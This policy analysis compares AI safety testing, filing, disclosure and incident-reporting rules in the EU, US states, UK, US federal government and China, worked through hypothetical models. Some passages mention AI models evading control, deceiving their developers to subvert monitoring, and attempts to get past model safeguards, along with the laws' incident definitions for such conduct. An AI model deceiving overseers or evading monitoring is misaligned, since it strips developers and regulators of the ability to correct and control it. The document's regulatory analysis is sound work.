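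This helps the regulator detect when a provider has trained its model to pass a familiar test. But officials examine the service the public will use, with its filters in place, and focus on what it says, so they would be unlikely to discover what the model could do for a skilled attacker who had removed its safeguards.

#### CAICT's evaluations

Institutes close to the state run the tests for more technical dangers. CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 with help from an industry alliance. Of the 15 models in its July 2025 risk grading, nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

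ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes other results from the institute. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the written reasoning they examined from DeepSeek's R1 model. A test that looked only at final answers could miss such content. CAICT also reported that one Chinese model's rate of harmful answers tripled when testers tried to induce them, but it did not name the model, so customers could not avoid it and rival testers could not check the finding.

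For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests cover coding models, AI smartphones and agents, among other things. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register, so the results may make Chinese models as a group look safer than they are.

#### A new state benchmark

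In July 2026, an institute under China's industry ministry began building another benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it is meant to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The plan includes human oversight and automated tests that give a model many unusual inputs. It lists 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard, which suggests that the institute started from the same list. If so, the benchmark would give companies a common way to run the tests they already need but would add little on weapons or loss of control.

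The institute recruited companies and experts to help build it. Companies know their models' weaknesses better than most outsiders do, but they also have an interest in how hard the tests are.

### What each tester can see

| Tester | What it can examine | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The model at every stage, its training data and all test results | The employer gains from a favourable result |
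| External evaluator | Whatever access the developer provides; the Code sets expectations for signatories | Short access, confidentiality terms, hope of future contracts |
| Illinois auditor | Records, internal controls and other material it reasonably needs | Does not judge whether the model is safe; the developer chooses and pays it |
| UK institute and CAISI | Whatever the developer agrees to show, plus government knowledge of threats | The developer can refuse; limited staff |
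| NSA under the June order | A model's cyber capabilities, if the developer volunteers it | Outsiders cannot check the benchmark |
| Chinese regulator | The service and the provider's filing documents | Concentrates on content |
| CAICT | Models that companies register, and others available to it | Companies can stay away; mostly anonymous results |

A short access period and a small staff matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a safeguard on Model B fails once in every 1,000 attempts to bypass it. A team with time for 200 attempts has about an 82% chance of seeing no failures (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82), and would need about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. Once the model is public, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 failures. An outside tester's report that it found nothing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the tester had and how much it tried. California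 dropped these details from SB 53.

Conflicts of interest can affect testers who never falsify anything. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model may soften its summary or agree not to publish. State institutes don't depend on fees, but they still need companies to invite them to test. If a British official publicly criticised a release, the company might offer less access next time.

The same small group of people also moves between the companies and the bodies that check them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. These moves spread scarce expertise, but they also make it harder to find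 a reviewer with no past or likely future tie to the company under review.

The Carnegie report defends SB 53's basic approach. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report argues that this gives governments evidence on which to base later rules without prescribing methods too early. It also says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

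California's SB 53 does much more to secure trust in developers' reports than to verify them. If Model B's developer reported a gain of 5 percentage points when the true figure was 25, the Attorney General could penalise it for a false statement. But SB 53 does not provide for anyone to repeat the experiment, so the state would probably find out only if an employee came forward or an outside researcher got a very different result after release. California's November 2026 recommendations propose compulsory independent testing, which would fill much of that gap.

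The value of external testing would depend on who chose the tester. Under the EU Code and the Illinois law, the developer chooses. A regulator could instead assign an evaluator from an approved list and charge the developer, so that the evaluator would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. California will have the start of such a list once it designates its first verification organisations, although SB 813 does not require developers to use it.

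## Scheduling tests and filings around a release

Outside testers working under the EU Code need about 20 business days with a model, and a Chinese regulator may need months, so a developer has to plan backwards from its launch date. It needs the regulator's acceptance before launching a public chatbot in China. In the EU and the US states, it has to submit or publish a report by launch but doesn't need permission. Other duties apply earlier, while the developer is still training the model or using it only internally.

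### The Chinese filing, step by step

The developer of Model C, the public chatbot in China, would go through five steps:

1. It assesses the service, or hires an institution to do so, using the question banks and pass marks described earlier. It usually completes the simpler algorithm filing first or at the same time.
2. It applies to the internet regulator in the province where it has registered its Chinese company. The application includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the blocked keywords and the test questions.
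3. Officials review the documents and try the chatbot through test accounts. If they object to its answers, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again.
4. The national CAC registers the service, which then receives a filing number.
5. Provincial regulators announce new filings as they happen, and the CAC periodically publishes a combined list. The developer displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

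The third step varies most. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous author Bit Wise, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Some sources said provincial officials ran their own tests, while others said the officials only forwarded documents to Beijing. Two years later there was still no single national checklist, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by Sabio, a company that helps foreign businesses file. Sabio warns that applications often stall because the assessment describes a safeguard that is missing or ineffective in the version officials test.

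No rule guarantees a processing time for filings. In Beijing, the average fell from four months to two after officials began guiding applicants individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A model that needs several rounds of changes may take longer than average, and Sabio still advises allowing several months.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had been filed in China by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, with another 955 applications registered through the lighter local process, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Providers completed about 30 filings a month in early 2026 and more than 60 a month by September and October.

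#### Whether filing is a licence

Under the written rules, filing appears to be a simple notice. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to the procedure for recommendation algorithms, under which a provider files within ten working days after its service begins. But Matt Sheehan, quoted in Bit Wise, found that regulators did not accept a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe, which made registration work more like licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reached nearly the opposite conclusion, citing lawyers who said that many companies merely had to register their assessments with local CAC offices.

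Sheehan's description better fits a chatbot running on the provider's own model. Lawfare describes registration as a condition of operating legally in the Chinese market. In Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau describes filing as a market-access procedure and warns companies not to treat it as proof of safety. Zhang's description may fit the lighter registration of applications that call a model already on the list.

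One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it changes the model and tries again, and the government publishes only the successes. Regulators can therefore keep a service off the market for a long time without formally refusing it, which is probably harder to challenge than an ordinary licence refusal.

#### What requires a new assessment

Chinese rules from 2018, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), list the events that require a new security assessment. A provider must report before launch if it adds a function that can shape opinion, or if new technology greatly changes the service's capacity to do so. It has 30 working days to report after marked growth in users that has a similar effect, a spread of unlawful content that existing safeguards could not control, or a written demand from officials.

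Model C's developer would have to assess public group chats before adding them, but if the chatbot suddenly became popular, it could do the assessment afterwards. For AI companions, *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a firmer trigger of one million registered users.

Changes to the model itself are harder to classify. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that no public rule specifies how much fine-tuning of a filed model requires a new filing. They would consider whether the weights changed, whether the model gained materially different abilities, and who controls and is responsible for the result. Sabio is stricter and expects almost any change to the weights to require a full filing.

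The CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were already listed. Developers update chatbots often, so most updates probably do not change the public record.

### The European Union

Model B's planned training run is far above 10^25 FLOP, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission could start before training does. Under the Code, the developer must complete its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office a copy within five business days.

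During training, the developer runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, for instance each time the total compute used doubles. These tests can be automated and fairly rough. They are meant to show whether the model is approaching a higher risk tier while the developer still has time to prepare safeguards.

The full assessment must be complete before release, and the AI Office must have the model report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office does not have to read or approve the report before the public gets access. A signatory acting in good faith may send the complete report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim report giving its reasons for going ahead, but it must still finish the assessment before release.

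After release, the signatory must update the report if it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds. For example, if the developer gives Model B a tool that lets it run code unattended for hours, and this materially changes the risk, the developer must repeat the assessment and update the report before customers get the tool. The signatory must also update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities have not changed or a stronger model is due within a month.

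### The US states

A large frontier developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It does not have to wait between publishing the report and opening the model to customers.

"Deploy" covers more than public release. In California, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other programs, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An outside laboratory can therefore test Model B for a month without triggering the report. If the developer gives it to 20 banks for daily work, the report is due when the banks get access, even if the public release comes later.

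SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change requires a new report, and must then follow that explanation. It could, for example, choose any change that moves the model into a higher risk tier, or any further training that uses more than 5% of the original compute. The compute threshold is easier to check, but it is further from the law's purpose and would miss the new tool for Model B, which involves no further training.

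Illinois adds a requirement that looks more like registration. Starting in 2027, large frontier developers that run frontier models there must have filed a disclosure statement with the state. METR notes that developers must renew it every year and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Operating without a current statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Because the statement covers the developer rather than a particular release, it should seldom affect a launch date once filed.

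#### The federal access window

The voluntary federal process could take more time than any state duty. A developer whose model meets the classified benchmark may give agencies access for up to 30 days, then release the model to trusted partners before the public. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) advises developers to consider building those 30 days into their plans, and warns that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

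OpenAI had a similar delay in June 2026, before the agencies' deadline for designing the process. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners on 26 June and released it broadly on 9 July, according to Hogue-Spears in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", but OpenAI's other customers waited 13 days for access.

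### Models used only inside the company

Some dangers do not depend on release. While only staff have access to a model, it can damage the developer's systems, evade control or help an employee commit a crime, and thieves can steal its weights. A company can also keep its best model unreleased and use it to build the next one. If testing duties begin at release, the developer may use such a model for months, or indefinitely, without those duties applying.

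In California, a large frontier developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule arranged with the state. The developer's framework must also explain how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

If the developer sends a summary and 2,000 employees start using Model B the next day, four months before release, officials might not receive another summary for almost three months. The law also requires a summary of "any assessment" but doesn't say how soon the developer must carry one out, so a developer whose framework sets a slow timetable might have little to report. The duty still gives officials some warning of a danger they would learn about too late from a report at launch.

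In the EU, signatories test during development, but the model report is due only when the model reaches the market, so a model kept for internal use may never need one. Neither China's filing rules nor the voluntary British and US federal arrangements oblige the developer to show such a model to anyone.

The first wide internal use of a model would be a better trigger. The developer could run its main tests for loss of control before giving the model access to company systems, and send the results to the regulator within days. It could test how the public might misuse the model closer to release. But developers would then test some versions they later abandon, so the duty would need a threshold, such as access for more than 100 staff or permission to act on important systems without supervision.

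### A calendar for Model B

Suppose all three state laws apply in full, and the developer wants to release Model B in the EU and the United States on the same day. The developer also plans a public chatbot in China and takes part in the federal process. Day 0 is the date of the public release.

| Day | What happens | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| −300 | Training begins, with a plan to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | None yet |
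| By −286 | Notice to the Commission | EU AI Act |
| By −258 | Safety framework complete | EU Code |
| −120 | Staff start using a nearly finished version; the developer applies to file the Chinese chatbot | Chinese filing rules |
| Every three months | Summary of any internal-use assessments | California |
| −75 to −47 | External evaluators test the model for 20 business days | EU Code |
| −44 to −14 | Federal agencies examine the model | Voluntary |
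| −14 | Trusted partners start using the model; transparency report published, Illinois statement on file | State laws |
| 0 | Public release; model report with the AI Office; Chinese launch if the filing is complete | EU Code, Chinese filing rules |
| By +21 | Complete model report, if the developer sent an interim one | EU Code |
| About +180 | Updated model report, if Model B is still among the developer's most capable | EU Code |

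The federal process makes the US transparency report due two weeks earlier, because the trusted partners use the model in their own work. The developer therefore cannot wait until the public launch to announce the model.

A late change to the model would disrupt the schedule much more. Suppose on day −20 engineers finish another round of reinforcement learning, which makes Model B much better at finding software flaws. The external evaluators tested the old version, federal agencies have spent 24 days on that version, and Chinese officials have it in their test accounts. If the evaluators started again at once, they would finish on day +8. A new federal window would run until day +10, and another two weeks with trusted partners would then move the public release to day +24.

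The developer could release the old version on time and keep the improvement for later. Or it could run a short comparison of the two versions and argue that the earlier results still hold. That argument would be reasonable if only the model's writing style had changed, but it would be hard to defend here because the change affects one of the dangers the evaluators tested for. The safest plan is to freeze the release version by day −75, though a company will find that difficult if a rival has just released a better model.

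If officials conducting the Chinese review ask for further fine-tuning on political questions in the last month before release, the changes could make the EU and US test results out of date. Keeping a separate version for China avoids this, but the developer then has two models to maintain and test.

### Approval or publication

Requiring approval before release gives the regulator a chance to stop a dangerous model. It also delays harmless products and gives officials a power they can use for other purposes, which in China is largely to control what chatbots say. Hogue-Spears argues that published requirements let prepared companies move quickly, and points out that Baidu released its Ernie Bot 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. But that interval does not show how long the review took, and Baidu could have started preparing well before the rules applied.

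Publishing at release is quicker and keeps the government out of the decision. Outsiders can criticise the developer's tests, but only after customers have the model. That delay matters less if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do the same, because anyone who downloaded them can keep using and altering the model.

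Suppose, using invented figures, that a 60-day review costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day, or $600 million in total. A dangerous model would cause $10 billion in damage if its weights were public, but $1 billion if the developer hosted it and could withdraw it. The review is worth its cost if its chance of preventing the damage exceeds 6% for the open-weight model or 60% for the hosted one. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the ability to withdraw the model.

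China reviews hosted chatbots closely, but ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* observes that Moonshot released the powerful open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 seemingly without close scrutiny. The article adds that the Chinese government does not appear to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. The EU and the US states do not require approval for open-weight releases either, although some bills in Congress would let the US government block dangerous models.

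The case for requiring approval is strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model near the frontier. A regulator could have 30 days to object, and the developer could publish if it did not. The regulator would have to give written reasons for an objection, and the developer could appeal. These rules would limit delay and political control, but the regulator would need testers who could reach a judgement within a month. For hosted models, requiring the report two weeks before release would probably be enough, so that someone outside the company could read it while the developer could still change its plans.

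## What must be published and what goes only to the regulator

Around the release of Model B, its developer reports largely the same tests to different readers. In the EU, the AI Office receives a detailed account in confidence, and the public gets a summary only in some cases. In the US states, the developer publishes a summary online in a transparency report, but officials don't routinely receive the evidence behind it. In China, regulators read the whole security assessment, while the public sees only a list of filed services.

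### The European Union

The European Commission's Code requires each signatory to give the AI Office a safety framework, which sets out its general method, and model reports, each covering one model or several closely related ones. Besides the risk tiers, safeguards and forecasts described earlier, the framework must explain who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model. Each new version of the framework must list the changes and the reasons for them.

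The model report is far more detailed. The European Commission lists its contents in the Code, and the main ones are:

- the model's architecture, training method, data, abilities and tendencies, and how the company has used it, including to build or test other models;
- how the developer wants the model to behave, including the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message);
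- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how staff ran and scored each test and how they drew out the model's full abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards, their known limits and the protection of the model's weights against theft;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random samples may be the most useful part for a sceptical official. A few conversations from Model B's novice trial could show that the stand-in problems were too easy, or that the model had refused to help and so looked less capable than it was. But if a fifth of the conversations had such a fault, five random samples would miss it about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 20 the chance of missing the fault falls to about 1%.

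The report must also describe what access and resources the outside evaluators had, unless the evaluators send that information to the AI Office themselves. The AI Office receives these details either way, but they might not be published. California's July 2025 bill would have made similar details public.

A signatory can remove material from the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it. If US agencies tested Model B against their classified benchmark, for example, the AI Office might not see the results. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Office to keep what it receives confidential. The signatory must also keep more detailed records of the model and its tests for at least ten years after release, in case the Office asks for them.

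#### When the public gets a summary

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

The Code does not say who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the signatory decides first. There is a good case for publishing Model B's result. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for instance, might screen orders more carefully if they knew that a new model had doubled novices' success on stand-in biology problems. The developer could reply that its filters have dealt with the danger and that the AI Office already knows about it. The Office could challenge that reply, but the public would struggle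 to do so without knowing the result.

Companies that build products on a general-purpose model receive a separate set of documents. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers these, along with the other documentation that every provider of such a model must prepare. A bank that builds a customer service tool on Model B would learn about the model's general abilities and limits, but would have no right under this chapter to the results of the biology trial.

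### The US states

In California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside testers and the protection of model weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every transparency report to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

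A developer may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The law sets no minimum level of detail. It does not require scores, sample sizes or examples of the model's answers, so a paragraph stating that staff found a biological risk and that filters now reduce it might be enough.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, lists nearly the same contents for New York's reports. Starting in 2028, Illinois adds the auditor's findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to METR. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can request further access. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years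 afterward.

#### What only the state sees

California receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, along with incident reports, through confidential channels. SB 53 exempts both, as well as employees' reports warning the state of a danger, from the Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. At the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need may read the internal-use summaries.

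For a model on general release, though, California's officials mostly see the same documents as the public. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU model report. An official who wanted to know how the developer had scored Model B's biology trial would have to ask, and if the developer refused, the Attorney General would probably have to open an investigation.

#### Redactions and false statements

A developer can redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. For example, Model B's developer might write that it removed two paragraphs on laboratory methods because they could help someone make a weapon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and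 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same rules in New York.

These rules are less protective than they look, because the developer writes the summary. If the developer leaves out the laboratory methods, it has no redactions to explain.

The ban on false statements partly limits this freedom. A developer may not make a materially "false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer also may not mislead people about whether it has followed its framework. Suppose Model B raises novices' success by 3 percentage points with its filters on and by 25 with them off. A report that gave only the first figure and called the model harmless could be misleading, particularly if testers had found an easy way past the filters. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it protects a developer that reports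 an honest test and later turns out to be wrong.

Outside testers often have secrets of their own, which complicates disclosure. Martinez (2025), writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that developers commonly sign non-disclosure agreements with the firms that help them build and evaluate models, and that SB 53 permits redactions only in published documents. The permission also mentions only the developer's own trade secrets, not a tester's. A developer can avoid most of the problem by reserving in its contracts the right to tell regulators and the public what the law requires. It should also help that the state receives summaries, which need not include a tester's questions.

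### China

The filing procedure does not require a Chinese provider to publish its assessment report, test questions or blocked keywords. The public can check whether a service appears on the official list, but the list doesn't always show which version officials examined. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found a single entry each for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, although each name covers many models.

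Some of this material is worth keeping secret, because a published keyword list would show users which words to avoid, and rival providers could train their models on a published question bank. Neither concern applies to the overall results. Model C's developer could disclose, without revealing any questions, that people had judged 930 of 1,000 answers acceptable.

CAICT's results are mostly anonymous and fill little of the gap. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that CAICT published them every quarter and tested 16 models in the last quarter of 2024, but that its updates had narrowed in scope. Another Chinese benchmark, SuperCLUE-Safety, had not added new models for about a year and a half.

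### The United Kingdom and the US federal government

No UK law requires AI developers to publish their safety policies, and the government relies on persuasion instead. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, ministers encouraged leading developers to publish theirs, and the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* argued that transparency could increase public trust and so help people adopt AI. What the AI Security Institute publishes about a model before release depends on its agreement with the developer. The institute named Claude Mythos Preview in its results on the simulated network attack, but another developer could insist on confidentiality.

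In the United States, CAISI faces the same limit when it tests a model with private weights. Outsiders would learn even less about the classified cyber benchmark, and might not even know that agencies had used it on Model B.

### What an outsider could learn about Model B

The table assumes that all the state laws apply in full, that the developer has signed the EU Code, and that it has filed a Chinese chatbot based on Model B.

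| Document | What it contains about Model B | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | Risk tiers, planned safeguards, forecasts | AI Office in full; the public may get a summary |
| EU model report | The novice trial in detail, sample conversations, weaknesses of the filters | AI Office in full; the public may get a summary |
| US state framework | The developer's thresholds and promises | Anyone, with redactions |
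| US transparency report | A summary of the biology assessment and its result; the extent of outside testing | Anyone, with redactions |
| California internal-use summary | Risks found from staff's use of the model | State officials who need it |
| Illinois audit report | Whether the developer substantially complied with the state's rules on frameworks and reports | Anyone, with redactions |
| Chinese filing documents | Results of the content tests, questions, keywords | Regulators |
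| Chinese public list | That the service has a filing number | Anyone |
| UK institute's results | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | The institute and the developer; the public if they agree |
| US classified evaluation | Cyber abilities | Agencies; the developer "as appropriate" |

Europeans can read the American documents online, so for models as large as Model B, California's law gives them information that the EU's own rules might not.

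Whether test information must be published depends heavily on the compute threshold. Model A, for example, needs no transparency report in the US states. It needs a full model report in the EU, but if the developer decides that no public summary is necessary, the public may learn nothing about the model's tests under any of the four regimes.

### How much developers publish in practice

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings from an October Reuters report. The researchers found a published safety result that they could match to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). Only nine releases (1.1%) had one available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety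 disclosure for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result tied to the model.

These figures are strong evidence that the companies publish little, and that when they do publish, customers usually already have the model. They don't measure how much the companies test, because a company that tests but publishes nothing looks the same in the data as one that doesn't test. Some of the 813 releases very likely went through the content tests required for filing, which produce a report for officials that isn't published.

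A count of releases also gives a small variant the same weight as a flagship. If a company released a large model with five smaller versions and published results only for the large one, its rate would be 17%, even though it had reported on the model most likely to be dangerous. The count also goes back to 2021, before the Interim Measures existed, when most models could do far less harm. A separate figure for flagship models released in 2026 would be more informative.

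The closest comparable evidence on Western developers from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies instead of counting releases. It gives failing grades to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral), and concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), found that the other companies were still far behind the leaders on basic transparency, but its evidence dates from before SB 53 took effect.

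The index gives good reason to doubt that poor safety practice is confined to Chinese companies. But its grades cover a company's safety work as a whole, so they don't show whether Western companies publish results for a larger share of their models than Chinese companies do. A company could publish candid reports and still fail because its safeguards were weak. The reviewers also couldn't read confidential model reports. xAI, for example, has signed the EU Code's safety chapter, and the AI Office may have seen a better or worse account of its testing than the public has.

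### The case for publication

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. The argument is that outsiders will do some of the checking. A biologist who reads that Model B's stand-in problems involved no practical laboratory work can point out what the trial missed. An academic group can repeat the test on the released model. If a rival publishes a trial with 400 people, customers may ask why Model B's developer used only 100.

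This works only if readers can tell whether a report is good or merely reassuring. A company that frankly describes a dangerous ability in its model may get worse press than a competitor that tested less and found nothing. The US laws reduce that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to publish something, but they don't specify the contents, so a cautious lawyer may still advise saying as little as possible.

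### The case for confidentiality

Some test results would be dangerous to publish. An attacker could use an exact list of the weapons-related problems that Model B solved to work out where the model could help, and a description of the questions that get past its filters would be even more dangerous. The EU model report also covers commercially valuable information that no developer would willingly reveal to its rivals, such as new training techniques and architectures that greatly improve efficiency.

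Confidentiality may also make reports more candid. In a confidential report to the AI Office, an engineer can admit that nobody understands why a model's filters fail more often in one language than in another. The company's lawyers would probably remove that admission from a public document, because it might alarm customers and later appear in a lawsuit. But a confidential report is useful only if a competent official reads it and is willing to act, since nobody else can catch a warning that the regulator overlooks.

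### Whether a redacted summary can serve both purposes

A summary can omit the dangerous details and still be useful if it includes the right facts. Model B's developer could publish the statement "We assessed biological risk under our framework. After safeguards, we consider the risk acceptable," but readers could not check that conclusion or make an informed argument against it.

The developer could instead report that 50 novices used a search engine and solved 25% of the problems, while 50 used Model B and solved 50%. These details would let a statistician estimate the uncertainty without helping anyone make a weapon. If each person attempted one problem, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 25-point gain runs from about 7 to 43 points, which overlaps all three of the developer's risk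 tiers. The short version omits this uncertainty, and no concern about public safety or trade secrets justifies the omission.

The developer could similarly improve the account of the safeguards by stating how many hours outside testers spent trying to get past the filters, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. It could do this without publishing the wording that worked.

Redaction is harder when publishing the main finding would be dangerous. If testers discovered that Model B could break into a widely used type of hospital software, even a one-line summary might prompt attackers to look for the flaw. The developer should tell the software's maker and the regulator first, and publish once hospitals have installed a fix. A short delay with a fixed end date is safer for the public than a permanent redaction, because people can eventually judge whether the secrecy was justified.

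Developers still choose what to leave out of the published report. In California, no official routinely compares that report with the full results. The EU's AI Office can do so for any model sold in both the EU and California, because it holds the detailed model report and can read the American one online. But its confidentiality duties would limit what it could tell California's Attorney General. A better law would combine the two approaches. It would require a public summary with a fixed list of facts, including sample sizes, scores, safety margins and outside testers' access, and give the regulator the full report so that it could correct a misleading summary.

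## Reporting incidents after release

A developer's report at release can describe only what its tests found, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that tests look for failures people have already thought of. Once the model is public, people attack it and put it to uses nobody tested, and some of the report's conclusions may turn out to be wrong. Regulators learn of these errors through incident reports.

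An incident can also oblige a developer to test again. The EU Code requires a signatory to update its model report if something undermines the justification in it, and lists serious incidents and near misses as events that may do so. Suppose Model B's developer released it because outside testers could not get past its biology filters, and two months later the police find that a novice got past them. The developer would have to reassess the filters, not just block that user. In China, a failure to contain unlawful content can likewise require a new security assessment. Under the US state laws, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, but the developer decides whether the response includes new tests.

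Developers also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Code signatories must therefore tell business customers and users how to report problems to them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal that accepts reports from the public as well as developers.

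### Definitions and deadlines

| Regime | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
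| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
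| China | Cybersecurity incident above the lowest grade | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Usually the provincial internet regulator |
| UK | No AI-specific duty | None | None |

METR gives 72 hours for both New York and Illinois, and the act as the Illinois General Assembly passed it confirms the Illinois figure.

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. It is any of the following:

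- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

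The duty applies to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold.

According to METR, the Code requires a signatory to follow its first report with updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns the signatory has seen in its monitoring, and what it has done or recommends.

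China's rules on cybersecurity incidents require much faster reporting but cover a different kind of incident. *AI incident reporting*, a review of national policies, describes the December 2023 draft, which sorted incidents into four grades of severity. The final rules took effect in November 2025. They apply to network operators and cover incidents that harm a network, an information system or its data. A large enough theft of Model C's user records could qualify, but a discovery that Model C could help someone build a weapon would not. Separately, the Interim Measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities, but they set no fixed deadline.

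*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California required AI-specific incident reporting. British companies must still report some AI incidents under general laws. For example, they have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator about a serious leak of personal data, whether or not AI caused it.

### Different kinds of harm

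California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also differ in their harm categories, according to a 2026 comparison by Gomez and others, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues. California's "critical safety incident" has no direct counterpart in the EU regime.

Suppose a user of Model B takes their own life after months of conversations in which the model encouraged their despair. If the developer has reason to think the model contributed, the Code requires it to report the death within ten days. California probably would not require a report, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold.

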